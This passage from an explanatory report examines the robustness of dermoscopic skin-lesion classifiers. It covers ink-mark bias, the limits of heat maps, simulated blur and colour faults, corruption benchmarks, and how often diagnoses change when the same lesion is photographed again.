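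Trivedi and Muppalla (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, used lesion-shaped masks, and their network did no better than ones trained without any clinically meaningful information, even though dermatologists rely on shape. This agrees with the small difference between 0.773 and 0.771 in the table.

These experiments show that the area around a lesion contains usable information, but they don't prove that skin classifiers ignore the lesion, as people often claim. The networks had trained on pictures with the lesion hidden, so they had nothing else to learn from. A network that can see the lesion may rely less on its surroundings. Not all of the surrounding information is spurious either, since the skin around a lesion can be medically relevant. Bissoto and colleagues also compare the 0.711 with an AUROC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, but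 the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, with the lesions visible, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis.

Removing the lesion's surroundings lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.815 on the ISIC images, while cropping raised it in Heidelberg. Shortcuts could explain the difference. The ISIC networks were trained and tested on images from the same collection, so background cues learned in training still helped in testing. In Heidelberg, every lesion in the marked set had ink, so the ink no longer carried any information about the diagnosis.

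### What heat maps can prove

Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the score. They used the simplest method, which calculates how much the score $s$ would change if the value $x_i$ of one pixel changed very slightly:

$$h_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The maps linked the blue marks to the false alarms. This supports the view that the ink itself caused them, rather than reddened skin or a change in framing.

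A heat map of this kind measures sensitivity to tiny changes, not the effect of removing the ink. If the network has already detected plenty of ink, slightly more or less may not change the score, so the ink can look unimportant even though it determined the outcome. An area can also look bright when removing it would barely change the score. No heat map can show why the network came to respond to ink; finding that out would require the training images.

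The maps can also be unreliable. Attia and Mukherjee warn that they are least trustworthy on images the model gets wrong, which include false alarms. They suggest recalculating each map after changing the image too slightly to see, then checking that the highlighted area stays in the same place. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried two common methods for making these maps and abandoned both, one because it failed on their complex architecture and the other because its maps were too coarse.

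The ink study's stronger evidence is its comparison of marked and unmarked pictures of the same nevi, which does not depend on heat maps. The limits of heat maps also matter to users, because FotoFinder's (2024) manual for Moleanalyzer pro version 6.1 describes a heat-map view. A bright patch over ink is a good reason to distrust a score, but the ink may still have affected the score when no such patch appears.

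### Newer versions of the product

No one appears to have published a retest of a newer version with ink or scale bars. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated version 3.4.1.0 in two Australian clinics without testing either. The classifier flagged 72 of 114 melanomas and cleared 139 of 259 other lesions, a specificity of 54% even without experimental marks. Doctors had found all of these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so they were probably harder to classify than the Heidelberg lesions. The 84.1% specificity in the ink study is therefore not a reliable estimate of the product's performance in routine use.

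In a later study, *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, the Heidelberg group cropped its close-up photographs partly to reduce the influence of skin markings.

FotoFinder (2025) addresses the problem in the manual for its online platform, which states that a lesion should be at least 30 mm from foreign bodies or markings, such as tattoos, to get an AI score. At that distance, a mark would normally be outside a dermoscopic picture. A ruler stuck to the skin presumably counts as a foreign body, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a scale bar that the instrument or software adds to the image. The manual also lists requesting a score for an unsuitable image, such as one with a visible tattoo, as foreseeable misuse. The company thus expects some doctors to break the rule, but there is no public measurement of how this affects the score.

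## What do lighting, colour and blur do to a classifier?

In simulations by Petrie and colleagues, strong blur cut a melanoma classifier's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.62 (0.50 is guessing). Colour casts and dim light lowered it less, and changes in colour saturation had almost no effect. These faults change how the lesion itself looks, rather than adding an object to the picture, as ink and scale bars do. Nearly all the measurements come from stored images degraded by software, and few tests have changed the actual lamp, focus or camera.

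### Turning a bad photograph into arithmetic

A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Most simulations do simple arithmetic on these numbers.

A weak lamp, daylight leaking in under the instrument or a phone's automatic exposure can make a picture too dark or too bright. Light also falls off towards the edge of the round dermatoscope lens, which is how *DermArtifactDB* explains the dark corners in many images. To simulate a change in brightness or contrast, software scales and shifts every pixel value $x$:

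$$x' = ax + b$$

Setting $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$ makes the picture 40% dimmer. To change contrast, the software sets $b = (1-a)m$, where $m$ is the average pixel value, so that values move away from the average or closer to it. The software then sets any value outside the scale to the nearest limit. If a picture is made 40% brighter, every value above 182 becomes 255, and the differences between pale areas disappear.

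Colour casts come from lamps of different colours and from automatic white balance, which gave one lesion a green tint in the measurements by Dugonik and colleagues. The usual model multiplies each colour channel by its own factor, or gain:

$$(R', G', B') = (g_R R,\; g_G G,\; g_B B)$$

Red, green and blue gains of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 change a patch of skin from (200, 150, 130) to (180, 150, 156), which looks noticeably bluer. Three equal gains would only change the brightness.

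Sensor noise has several causes. Light arrives in packets called photons, and the number that hits a pixel varies at random, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists as shot noise. The variation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average and about 10% for one that collects 100, so dim pictures are grainier. Heat and poor light also cause electronic noise, according to *Know What You do Not Know* (2025). Software imitates noise by adding a random number to each pixel value. JPEG compression, which most phones use to save space, divides the picture into small blocks and stores each block's fine detail less precisely than its broad tones.

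Shrinking a picture to the network's input size can reduce noise and blur already in it. Suppose a phone takes a photograph 3,000 pixels wide and the software averages it down to 300. Each final pixel then combines about 100 original ones, which reduces independent noise to about a tenth. A blur 5 pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel. Software that adds the same noise or blur after the picture has been shrunk misses this reduction, so it can make a harmless fault look serious.

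### How blur removes a pigment pattern

A lens that focuses slightly above or below the skin spreads the light from each point over a small disc. If the hand moves during the exposure, the light spreads along a line instead. Software simulates both by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours:

$$x'_i = \sum_j k_j\, x_{i+j}, \qquad \sum_j k_j = 1$$

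The weights $k_j$ form the kernel. A wider kernel gives a stronger blur, and a kernel that extends in only one direction gives motion blur.

Many moles have a pigment network, a grid of brown lines around paler holes. An even grid is typical of a nevus, while lines that vary in darkness or spacing can be a sign of melanoma. The table gives the pixel values along one row of an even grid and one row of an uneven grid, with low numbers for dark lines. Both patterns repeat every six pixels.

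| | Even grid | Uneven grid |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90, 180, 180, 90, 180, 180 | 30, 180, 180, 150, 180, 180 |
| Each pixel averaged over 3 | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 130, 130, 170, 170, 170, 130 |
| Each pixel averaged over 6 | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 |

The narrow blur erases the even grid and reduces the range of the uneven one from 150 to 40. The wider blur makes the two rows identical, so neither a network nor a dermatologist could use them to tell the moles apart.

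Petrie and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. A kernel of this kind reduces the contrast of a wave-like pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels to a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

of what it was. The table applies this formula to the four blur levels they tested, for a fine pattern that repeats every 10 pixels and a coarse one that repeats every 50. The last two columns give the AUROC they measured for telling melanomas from other lesions.

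| $\sigma$ in pixels | Fine contrast left | Coarse contrast left | AUROC, Wide ResNet | AUROC, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 82% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2.17 | 39% | 96% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3.33 | 11% | 92% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 4.50 | 2% | 85% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Performance fell as the images lost fine detail, while the overall shape and large colour patches remained. This fits Petrie and colleagues' view that fine features matter for classification.

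### Which fault costs the most

The two networks in that table were Inception-v3 and Wide ResNet-101-2, a version of ResNet with more filters in each layer. Petrie and colleagues trained both on images from the ISIC Archive. They first cropped the images by hand, because several thousand nevus images had a large coloured disk beside the lesion and early tests had shown that the networks were using the disks as a cue. The training set for the melanoma task contained 4,319 images, 40% of them melanomas. The results are averages over nine random splits of the data.

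The researchers then added six kinds of fault to the test images, each at four levels. The next table gives the results on the melanoma task at the most extreme levels, with specificity measured at a sensitivity of 84%.

| Simulated fault | AUROC, Wide ResNet | AUROC, Inception-v3 | Specificity, Wide ResNet | Specificity, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 | 85% | 83% |
| Blur | 0.62 | 0.72 | 35% | 49% |
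| Motion blur | 0.78 | 0.82 | 63% | 67% |
| Blue cast | 0.81 | 0.82 | 67% | 66% |
| Red cast | 0.87 | 0.87 | 77% | 74% |
| 40% dimmer | 0.84 | 0.79 | 72% | 64% |
| 40% brighter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 74% | 76% |
| 75% more saturated | 0.91 | 0.90 | 83% | 81% |

Wide ResNet wrongly flagged 15% of non-melanoma lesions, which included other skin cancers, as melanoma, and blur raised this to 65%. Motion blur did less harm even though its kernel was longer, possibly because it removes detail in only one direction. Petrie and colleagues conclude that networks can tolerate some shaking of the hand. Small changes in brightness also made little difference, since making pictures 20% dimmer or brighter lowered AUROC by at most 0.02.

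These figures probably understate the harm from a change in light or colour. The researchers had to choose a new threshold for each kind of damaged image to keep sensitivity at 84%, whereas a product in a clinic keeps the threshold it came with. If dim light lowered every score, such a product would miss melanomas, and AUROC would not reflect this.

Other features of the experiment may exaggerate the harm. Petrie and colleagues chose the levels by looking at ordinary smartphone photographs of moles from the MoleMapper collection, then applied them to dermoscopic images. Conditions vary less under a dermatoscope, so the worst levels may be rare in dermoscopy. The researchers say they do not know how closely their blur levels match real photographs, and they call the numbers preliminary. The levels also have no common unit across faults, so blur ranks as the worst partly because of how strongly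 they chose to apply it.

The colour casts are a rough imitation too. Petrie and colleagues added a fixed amount to the red channel, or subtracted it for a blue cast, instead of multiplying by a gain. Subtracting 74 from the red value turns the earlier patch of skin, (200, 150, 130), into (126, 150, 130), which is closer to greyish green than to blue. In the dark parts of a lesion, any red value below 74 drops to zero, whereas a white-balance error would only weaken the red. The subtraction also darkens the picture, but only by about 14% in this example. Dimming of 20% did almost no harm, so the colour change must account for most of the loss.

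The second task was to decide whether a lesion needed a biopsy or only follow-up. Without faults, both networks reached a suspiciously high AUROC of 0.99. The labels depended partly on doctors' decisions, because any lesion sent to a pathologist counted as "biopsy", even if it turned out to be a nevus. Clinics differ in how often they biopsy and which cameras they use, so the networks may have learned to recognise the source of a picture by its colours, as they had done with the coloured disks. That would help to explain why the blue cast lowered AUROC more on this task (by 0.15 for both networks) than on the melanoma task (by 0.11 and 0.09), but nobody has tested this explanation.

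Petrie and colleagues say the blue cast had the "more pronounced effect" on the biopsy task. If they are comparing it with blur, this is true only of Wide ResNet, whose AUROC fell to 0.84 with the blue cast and 0.87 with blur. Inception-v3's AUROC fell to 0.84 with the cast and 0.78 with blur.

How much a fault matters in practice also depends on how often it occurs, which Petrie and colleagues compare to calculating risk. Severe blur lowers Wide ResNet's specificity on the melanoma task by 50 points. If it affected 2% of photographs, the average drop across all photographs would be 1 point. A moderate blue cast that lowers specificity by 8 points would cause the same average drop if it affected about 12% of photographs. The group was counting faults in more than 8,000 smartphone photographs to decide which faults deserve attention first.

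### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture?

A classifier can fail on a degraded image because the evidence needed for the diagnosis is gone, as in the blurred rows of pixels, and the only remedy is a better photograph. It can also fail because the image looks unlike anything in its training set, even though the image may still contain everything needed for the diagnosis.

Inception-v3's AUROC fell to 0.79 on pictures made 40% dimmer and to 0.87 on pictures made 40% brighter. The larger drop suggests that the dim pictures were unlike those the classifier was trained on, because dimming removes less information than brightening. Software could multiply a dimmed picture's values back up and lose only some rounding, whereas brightening destroys the differences between pale areas.

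*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated faults in 12 sets of medical images. Its dermoscopy part, DermaMNIST, uses the HAM10000 images at 224 by 224 pixels. The 15 faults are JPEG compression and pixelation; four types of noise; defocus, motion and zoom blur; higher and lower brightness and contrast; and two specific to dermoscopy, black corners and printed characters from a camera display. Each fault has five levels, which gives 75 damaged versions of every test image.

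A small network, ResNet18, trained on 7,007 clean images, had an average AUROC of 0.781 on corrupted images (the multi-class version, since there were seven diagnoses). When Di Salvo and colleagues included the same corruptions in training, the average rose to 0.944. A network can only use information that is in the image, so most of the corrupted images must have kept most of the evidence. Part of the gain may come from generally better training, which would also improve results on clean images. But the network gained only 0.068 when it trained on families of corruption other than the one tested, so training on the same kind of corruption seems to matter.

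The 0.944 is an average over mild and severe levels of very different faults, so it does not show that strong blur leaves the evidence in an image intact. A network could do well on dimmed or compressed pictures and still fail on badly blurred ones. Di Salvo and colleagues also applied the faults to images that were already small, so the noise did not go through the averaging that happens when a phone photograph is shrunk.

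To compare architectures, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. By this measure, a program that called every HAM10000 image a nevus would score only 14%. Balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, they added up the errors $E$ over the five levels $s$ and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network that serves as a yardstick:

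$$BE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The ratio is a percentage, so 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. A low value can come from good accuracy on clean images as well as from resistance to corruption, so a relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images. The comparison by type of corruption averages all 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, so it doesn't show which type is worst in dermoscopy.

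### A benchmark with hidden answers

Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) built the test in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* from previously unpublished dermoscopic images. The base set, Skin Archive Munich (SAM), has 319 unmodified images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of nevi, all diagnosed by biopsy. SAM-C ("corrupted") contains versions with simulated low quality, and SAM-P ("perturbed") contains versions with small changes, used to measure how stable predictions are. All four convolutional networks they tested were susceptible to both kinds of change.

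They released the images without the diagnoses and asked other groups to submit predictions for scoring. Developers therefore cannot tune a network to the correct answers, which they can do with HAM10000. Other groups can calculate flip rates themselves, but they need the Munich labels to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

The biopsies make these labels more reliable than those in HAM10000, where only about half the diagnoses come from a pathologist. The nevi are also harder to classify than average, because doctors seldom biopsy a mole that looks harmless. Melanomas make up 61% of the set, far more than in a clinic, so overall accuracy on SAM is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use. The margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points for a sensitivity of 80% and about ±7 for a specificity of 80%. Comparing clean and altered versions of the same pictures can detect smaller differences.

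SAM-C and SAM-P use real photographs of lesions, but all the alterations are simulated, not made by changing the lighting or moving the lens.

### Searching for the worst colour

In the experiment by Petrie and colleagues, Wide ResNet's specificity on the melanoma task averaged 75% over all 24 combinations of fault and level, 10 points below its value on clean images. In the worst combination, it was 50 points below the clean value. An attacker could search for the most harmful fault for each lesion, which may do more damage than any single row of the table shows.

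According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues at King's College London carried out such a search, altering the colour balance and rotation of images so that a network trained to separate melanomas from nevi misclassified them. They found similar weaknesses after retraining the model on different data, so the problem was not limited to one training set.

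This colour change counts here as a digital attack because it alters a stored image. But it is closer to a physical attack than the usual faint pixel changes are, since a different lamp or white balance could shift the colours in a similar way. A pixel attack on a 299-by-299 image has 268,203 values to adjust, while a colour balance has three gains, one of which mostly sets the brightness. The search is therefore small, and an ordinary camera could produce a harmful combination by accident. Rotation is even easier to produce, and *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* found that simple transformations of this sort caused wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

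The seriousness of the attack depends on how large the colour changes were and how many images they affected, but Healio's account gives neither figure. Errors caused by a change too small for a doctor to notice would be a serious weakness, whereas an obvious change would probably prompt someone to take another photograph.

The network's initial confidence should matter as well. Classifiers of this type convert an internal value, the log-odds, into a score $p$ between 0 and 1:

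$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A melanoma with a score of 0.60 has log-odds of about 0.41, and one with a score of 0.95 has log-odds of about 2.94. At a threshold of 0.50, the classification changes when the log-odds fall below zero. If the log-odds changed in proportion to the colour shift, overturning the more confident prediction would take a shift about seven times as large. Real networks respond less evenly than this, so a high score gives some protection against colour shifts but doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold.

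### Photographs with real faults

Healio also reports that networks diagnosed skin cancer with different accuracy on pictures from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera. Du-Harpur and colleagues thought colour balance might explain part of the difference. This evidence comes from real cameras but doesn't isolate colour, because phones also differ in lens, resolution, compression and how strongly their software sharpens edges. Researchers could test the colour explanation by photographing a colour chart with each device, correcting the pictures accordingly and checking whether the gap in accuracy closes.

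Phone software can also impair clinicians' diagnoses. HCPLive's *Study Highlights Necessity of Image Quality for Deep Learning Model Diagnostic Success* describes an experiment with high-dynamic-range (HDR) images, which are processed to keep detail in both dark and bright areas. The HDR images, which simulated smartphone technology, lowered the diagnostic performance of both a convolutional network and clinicians. A doctor who looks at the same processed picture may therefore not catch the network's mistake.

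Existing image collections include naturally blurred pictures. In the experiments for *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), doctors flagged some dermatoscopic images as low in quality, typically because they were blurred or showed the important features only in part. According to the paper, the models often guessed on such images. Without a sharp photograph of the same lesion, it is hard to say how many of the models' errors the blur caused. Some of these lesions might have been difficult to classify in any picture. Operators may also find it harder to focus on certain lesions, such as raised ones, in which case blur would be correlated with diagnosis.

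*Automatic Focus Assessment on Dermoscopic Images Acquired with Smartphones* describes a collection of focused and unfocused mole pictures taken with several phone models. The team wanted to detect poor focus, not measure its effect on diagnosis, and they labelled the images themselves without consulting a dermatologist. If the collection includes sharp and blurred pictures of the same moles, researchers could run a classifier on both and count how often its answer changes.

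The most informative experiment would photograph each lesion with two devices, and twice with one of them to measure ordinary variation between shots. If switching devices turned 15% of predictions from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 10 points. A standard paired test would need about 155 lesions to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Detecting the same fall in sensitivity would require about 155 melanomas.

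## Does the diagnosis change when the same mole is photographed again?

The diagnosis stays the same for most moles but changes for a minority, even when nobody has drawn on the skin or changed the lamp. When Zimmermann and colleagues rephotographed lesions in 2026, Moleanalyzer pro switched between "benign" and "malignant" on about one repeat photograph in 13. In an earlier test of a research network, 30% of lesions got conflicting answers. The first figure counts photographs and the second counts lesions, and the photographs in the earlier test also differed more from one another.

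Repeat photographs are the natural control for experiments on physical attacks. Nobody adds anything to the scene or tries to fool the network, but the angle, pressure, framing and exposure still change a little. Even a shift of a few camera pixels changes the network's input, because the software averages different pixels together when it shrinks the picture. These accidental differences change some diagnoses without any attack, and they account for an unknown part of the 50% flip rate for drawn marks in PADv1.

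### How different were the photographs?

The 30% comes from *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), by Albert Young and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. Their main model averaged the predictions of five SE-ResNet-50 networks and separated melanomas from nevi about as well as dermatologists did. They tested it on pictures that a Veterans Affairs hospital had collected for remote diagnosis. Of 79 lesions with more than one picture, 24 got inconsistent predictions. With so few lesions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 41%.

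Clinics that send pictures for remote diagnosis usually photograph a lesion from several angles and at several magnifications, sometimes both with and without a dermatoscope. The 30% therefore includes the effect of these differences as well as the effect of repeating the same shot.

*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* describes a Heidelberg experiment in which Moleanalyzer pro classified a dermoscopic image and an ordinary close-up of each of 350 lesions. The paper's German version, *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN*, reports that the classifier was right on both images for 203 lesions, wrong on both for 33, right only on the dermoscopic image for 76 and right only on the close-up for 38. Because there were only two possible answers, the class changed for the 114 lesions (33%) that it got right on just one image. Mixed types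 of photograph could thus account for much of the 30% in San Francisco, although the networks and lesions were different.

Zimmermann and colleagues varied the conditions much less. Their poster, from MedUni Vienna's *AI in Dermatology Summit 2026*, covers 2,744 images of 385 lesions, about seven per lesion, all taken with the same model of video dermatoscope. The images differed in rotation (by quarter turns) or zoom (30× or 40×), or were simply separate shots. The chance that the predicted class changed was 7.5% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 9.2%).

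| Experiment | Lesions | Differences between images | Changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, repeat photographs | 79 | Angle, magnification, sometimes the instrument | 30% of lesions |
| San Francisco, altered copies | 101 | Rotation, mirroring, brightness, contrast (software) | 16% of lesions |
| Heidelberg, dermoscopy and close-up | 350 | With or without a dermatoscope | 33% of lesions |
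| Heidelberg, repeat photographs | 385 | Quarter turns, zoom, separate shots | 7.5% per repeat photograph |

Agreement in the 2026 test was highest between separate shots taken at the same zoom and orientation, so the diagnosis probably changes in fewer than 7.5% of plain retakes on that equipment. Agreement may be lower with a phone clipped to a handheld dermatoscope, because focus, exposure and angle are harder to hold constant.

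The altered copies in the table are simulations. Young and colleagues rotated, mirrored, brightened or dimmed stored images, which produced wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014. But a lesion counted as inconsistent if any one of its altered copies crossed the threshold, so the experiment was closer to a search for the worst version than to a random retake. The networks made these errors even though they had been trained on images altered in the same ways. Maron and colleagues studied the same brittleness in three common architectures in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*.

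### What an agreement coefficient measures

Researchers often summarise repeat photographs with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between lesions, as opposed to differences between photographs of one lesion:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_P^2}$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the lesions' typical scores, and $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of scores among photographs of the same lesion. The ICC is 1 when all photographs of a lesion get the same score, and 0 when two photographs of the same lesion are no more alike in score than photographs of two different lesions.

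Zimmermann and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.872. Goessinger, Cerminara and colleagues found lower values, 0.80 and 0.67, for two commercial networks at University Hospital Basel in *Consistency of convolutional neural networks in dermoscopic melanoma recognition* (2024). They used five photographs of each of 116 moles and other melanocytic lesions on the torsos of 66 patients. The ISIC Archive now hosts these photographs.

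The labels for these numbers depend on the scale. Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, describe two scales. On one, values of 0.75 or higher are "excellent", the word Zimmermann and colleagues also use for their 0.872. On the other, only values above 0.90 are "excellent", so 0.872 is "good" and 0.67 is "moderate".

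The ICC rises when the lesions in a sample differ more from one another, as Królikowska and colleagues point out, so the Basel photographs, or the networks tested there, were not necessarily noisier. Suppose the scores for repeated photographs of one lesion have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the lesions' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the ICC is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90. If the lesions are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC drops to 0.69, although the scores for each lesion are just as repeatable.

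The Heidelberg sample contained 385 lesions, 74 of them malignant, including cancers that do not arise from pigment cells, while the Basel sample was limited to melanocytic lesions on the torso. If noise were equal in both samples, an ICC of 0.67 in Basel would require only that typical scores there spread about 55% as widely as in Heidelberg, which is plausible. The gap between the two Basel networks is easier to interpret because both scored the same photographs, but it too may reflect one network spreading its scores more widely.

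An ICC also doesn't account for the classifier's decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a lesion whose score moves from 0.45 to 0.55 gets a different diagnosis, while one that moves from 0.05 to 0.15 does not, yet both add the same amount to the noise. Królikowska and colleagues note that the ICC also assumes normally distributed measurements. Classifier scores often cluster near 0 and 1, which is another reason to report changed diagnoses alongside the coefficient.

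### From photographs to lesions

The 7.5% is a rate per repeat photograph, whereas the 30% from San Francisco is a share of lesions that had at least one inconsistency among their pictures. To compare them, suppose a doctor takes four more photographs of each lesion, and each has an independent 7.5% chance of getting a different class from the original. The share of lesions with at least one change would be

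$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^4 \approx 0.27.$$

So a rate of one in 13 photographs could correspond to more than one in four lesions (27%). This is close to the San Francisco test's 30% partly by luck, since that test used a different network and threshold and more varied pictures. But the calculation shows that per-photograph and per-lesion rates can differ fourfold even when the classifiers behave similarly.

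The 27% figure assumes, for illustration, that changes in diagnosis are independent across photographs. Four photographs at 7.5% each give an average of 30 changes per 100 lesions. Those changes would affect 30 lesions if no lesion changed twice, but only 7.5 if the same lesions changed every time. The true share lies between these limits, and 27% is near the top.

A more realistic example has 80 stable lesions and 20 borderline ones, and the network calls each borderline lesion malignant on a random quarter of its photographs. Two photographs of a borderline lesion then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, which gives 7.5% across all 100 lesions, the same rate as in Heidelberg. In a series of five photographs, 76% of the borderline lesions would show at least one disagreement, which is 15% of all lesions rather than 27%. Most patients would never see a change, but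 a few would see one in most series of repeated photographs.

### Why changes cluster near the threshold

The predicted class changes only when the score crosses the threshold, which is more likely if the lesion's typical score is close to it. The next table assumes a threshold of 0.50 and scores that are normally distributed around each lesion's typical score with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Typical score | Chance that one photograph scores below 0.50 | Chance that two photographs disagree |
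|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.70 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.90 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Evidence for this pattern comes from other fields of medicine. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) compared images of the same patient from the same visit. Ordinary two-class networks classified these images differently in 23% of cases when screening for cervical cancer, 22% when judging breast density and 31% when grading an eye disease of premature babies. In the paper's plots, scores differed most for cases whose average score was near a boundary between classes.

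That pattern is partly arithmetic, since two scores that average 0.05 can differ by at most 0.10, while two that average 0.50 can differ by as much as 1. More importantly, few cases near a boundary had closely matching scores. Lemay and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which rewards confident answers and discourages scores near 0.50. A case that should score in the middle may therefore get 0.1 on one image and 0.9 on the next.

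In their most extreme example, two images of a cervix with precancerous changes, taken on the same day, scored 0.01 and 0.98. If scores varied only as much as the table above implies, such a jump would be practically impossible. A lesion can therefore be borderline on average without any single photograph scoring near 0.50, and a doctor who sees one confident score can't be sure that a second photograph would score similarly.

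The flip rate also depends on how many patients have lesions that the network might flag. Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, screened 1,204 pigmented lesions in Basel, and the FotoFinder system marked 47 of them (3.9%) as suspicious. If it also flagged 47 lesions in a second round of photographs, at most 94 lesions (7.8%) could have changed class, and only if the two sets didn't overlap at all. The flip rate in screening can therefore be low even when the system flags very different lesions each time. In the 2026 Heidelberg sample, by contrast, the network flagged about 106 of 385 lesions (28%) on the baseline images.

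### High reliability, or relevant changes?

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the classifier is highly robust, but also that small differences between photographs can occasionally change the diagnosis. They base the first conclusion on the ICC of 0.872 and an average score change of 0.102, which they call minor. Both figures are averages over all lesions. An average change of 0.102 could mean that nearly every score moves by about 0.1, or that 85% of scores move by 0.02 and the other 15% by 0.57, which would be far more worrying for the patients concerned.

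The less favourable reading is based on the 7.5% figure. A lesion has only one true diagnosis, so when two answers conflict, one must be wrong. If 7.5% of pairs conflict and the classifier is as accurate on repeat photographs as on the originals, then it is right only on the original for 3.75% of lesions and right only on the repeat for another 3.75%.

On the baseline images, the network had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%, so it misclassified about 44 of 385 lesions, or 11.4%. Another photograph would have corrected about a third of these errors (3.75 ÷ 11.4) and made about 4% of the correct answers wrong. Random changes of this kind cancel out in a product's overall accuracy, so a conventional accuracy test does not reveal them, but they can change the diagnosis for someone whose doctor takes one photograph and acts on the result.

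A change in the score between photographs can determine whether a mole is removed. In the screening study by Jahn and colleagues, a score above a fixed cut-off could justify an excision even if the dermatologist saw nothing suspicious. Goessinger and colleagues used a stricter rule, performing a biopsy only when they suspected melanoma or when two scores in a row were elevated. If a harmless mole has a 30% chance of an elevated score on each photograph, requiring two in a row cuts the chance of a needless biopsy to 9%. But if a melanoma has an 80% chance of an elevated score on each photograph, the same requirement would lead to a biopsy only 64% of the time, so it is safe only if the doctor can still order a biopsy on suspicion alone.

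Zimmermann and colleagues do not say how many of the changes involved malignant lesions, so it is unclear whether the changes would mainly cause false alarms or missed cancers. They advise using the classifier to support a doctor's decision, not as a standalone diagnostic instrument. The 7.5% figure supports that advice better than the description "high robustness", at least for decisions based on a single photograph.

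### Averaging several photographs

A simple way to reduce this noise is to take several photographs and average their scores. If a melanoma scores 0.46, 0.58 and 0.61, a doctor who takes only the first picture gets the answer "benign", while the average of 0.55 is above the threshold for melanoma.

If the errors in $k$ photographs are independent, the ICC of their average is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}.$$

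Averaging three photographs would raise the two Basel coefficients from 0.80 to 0.92 and from 0.67 to 0.86.

In *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023) trained a ConvNeXt network on public images and tested it on 293 melanomas and 363 nevi from eight German hospitals. Dermatologists photographed each lesion six times, varying the angle, position and light mode. The researchers then compared the network's score for one photograph with its average score over all six.

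Averaging the scores across photographs of the same mole raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.930. Five repeats of the analysis with other randomly chosen single photographs gave single-photograph AUROCs between 0.907 and 0.916, so the gain was between 0.014 and 0.023. The averaged scores also matched the actual frequency of melanoma more closely, with the average calibration error falling from 0.131 to 0.072.

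Hekler and colleagues divided the six photographs into groups to test whether averaging made the scores steadier. Across three single photographs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.149 on average. Across three averages of two photographs each, they differed by 0.115, which is 23% less. The difference between two scores fell by 30%, from 0.094 for single photographs to 0.066 for averages of three. Independent, normally distributed noise would have produced larger reductions, of 29% and 42%. One explanation is that most scores barely change while a few change a lot. Averaging would make each large change smaller, but a larger share of the averages would include one.

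An easier alternative is to take one photograph and have software make rotated, zoomed, brightened and warped copies of it. In Hekler and colleagues' test, this raised the AUROC to 0.929, compared with 0.930 for real photographs. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but it was not consistent across the repeated analyses, and they see no practical difference in accuracy. But the copies did not make the scores steadier from one real photograph to the next. Young and colleagues found no gain in AUROC from altered copies.

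Altered copies contain no new information about the lesion. If a reflection or a hair hides part of a mole, it hides the same part in every copy, whereas another photograph may show that part. Some of the benefit of real photographs may come from combining polarised and non-polarised light, so five more pictures in the same mode might help less. Averaging does not remove a fault that all the photographs share, such as ink beside the mole.

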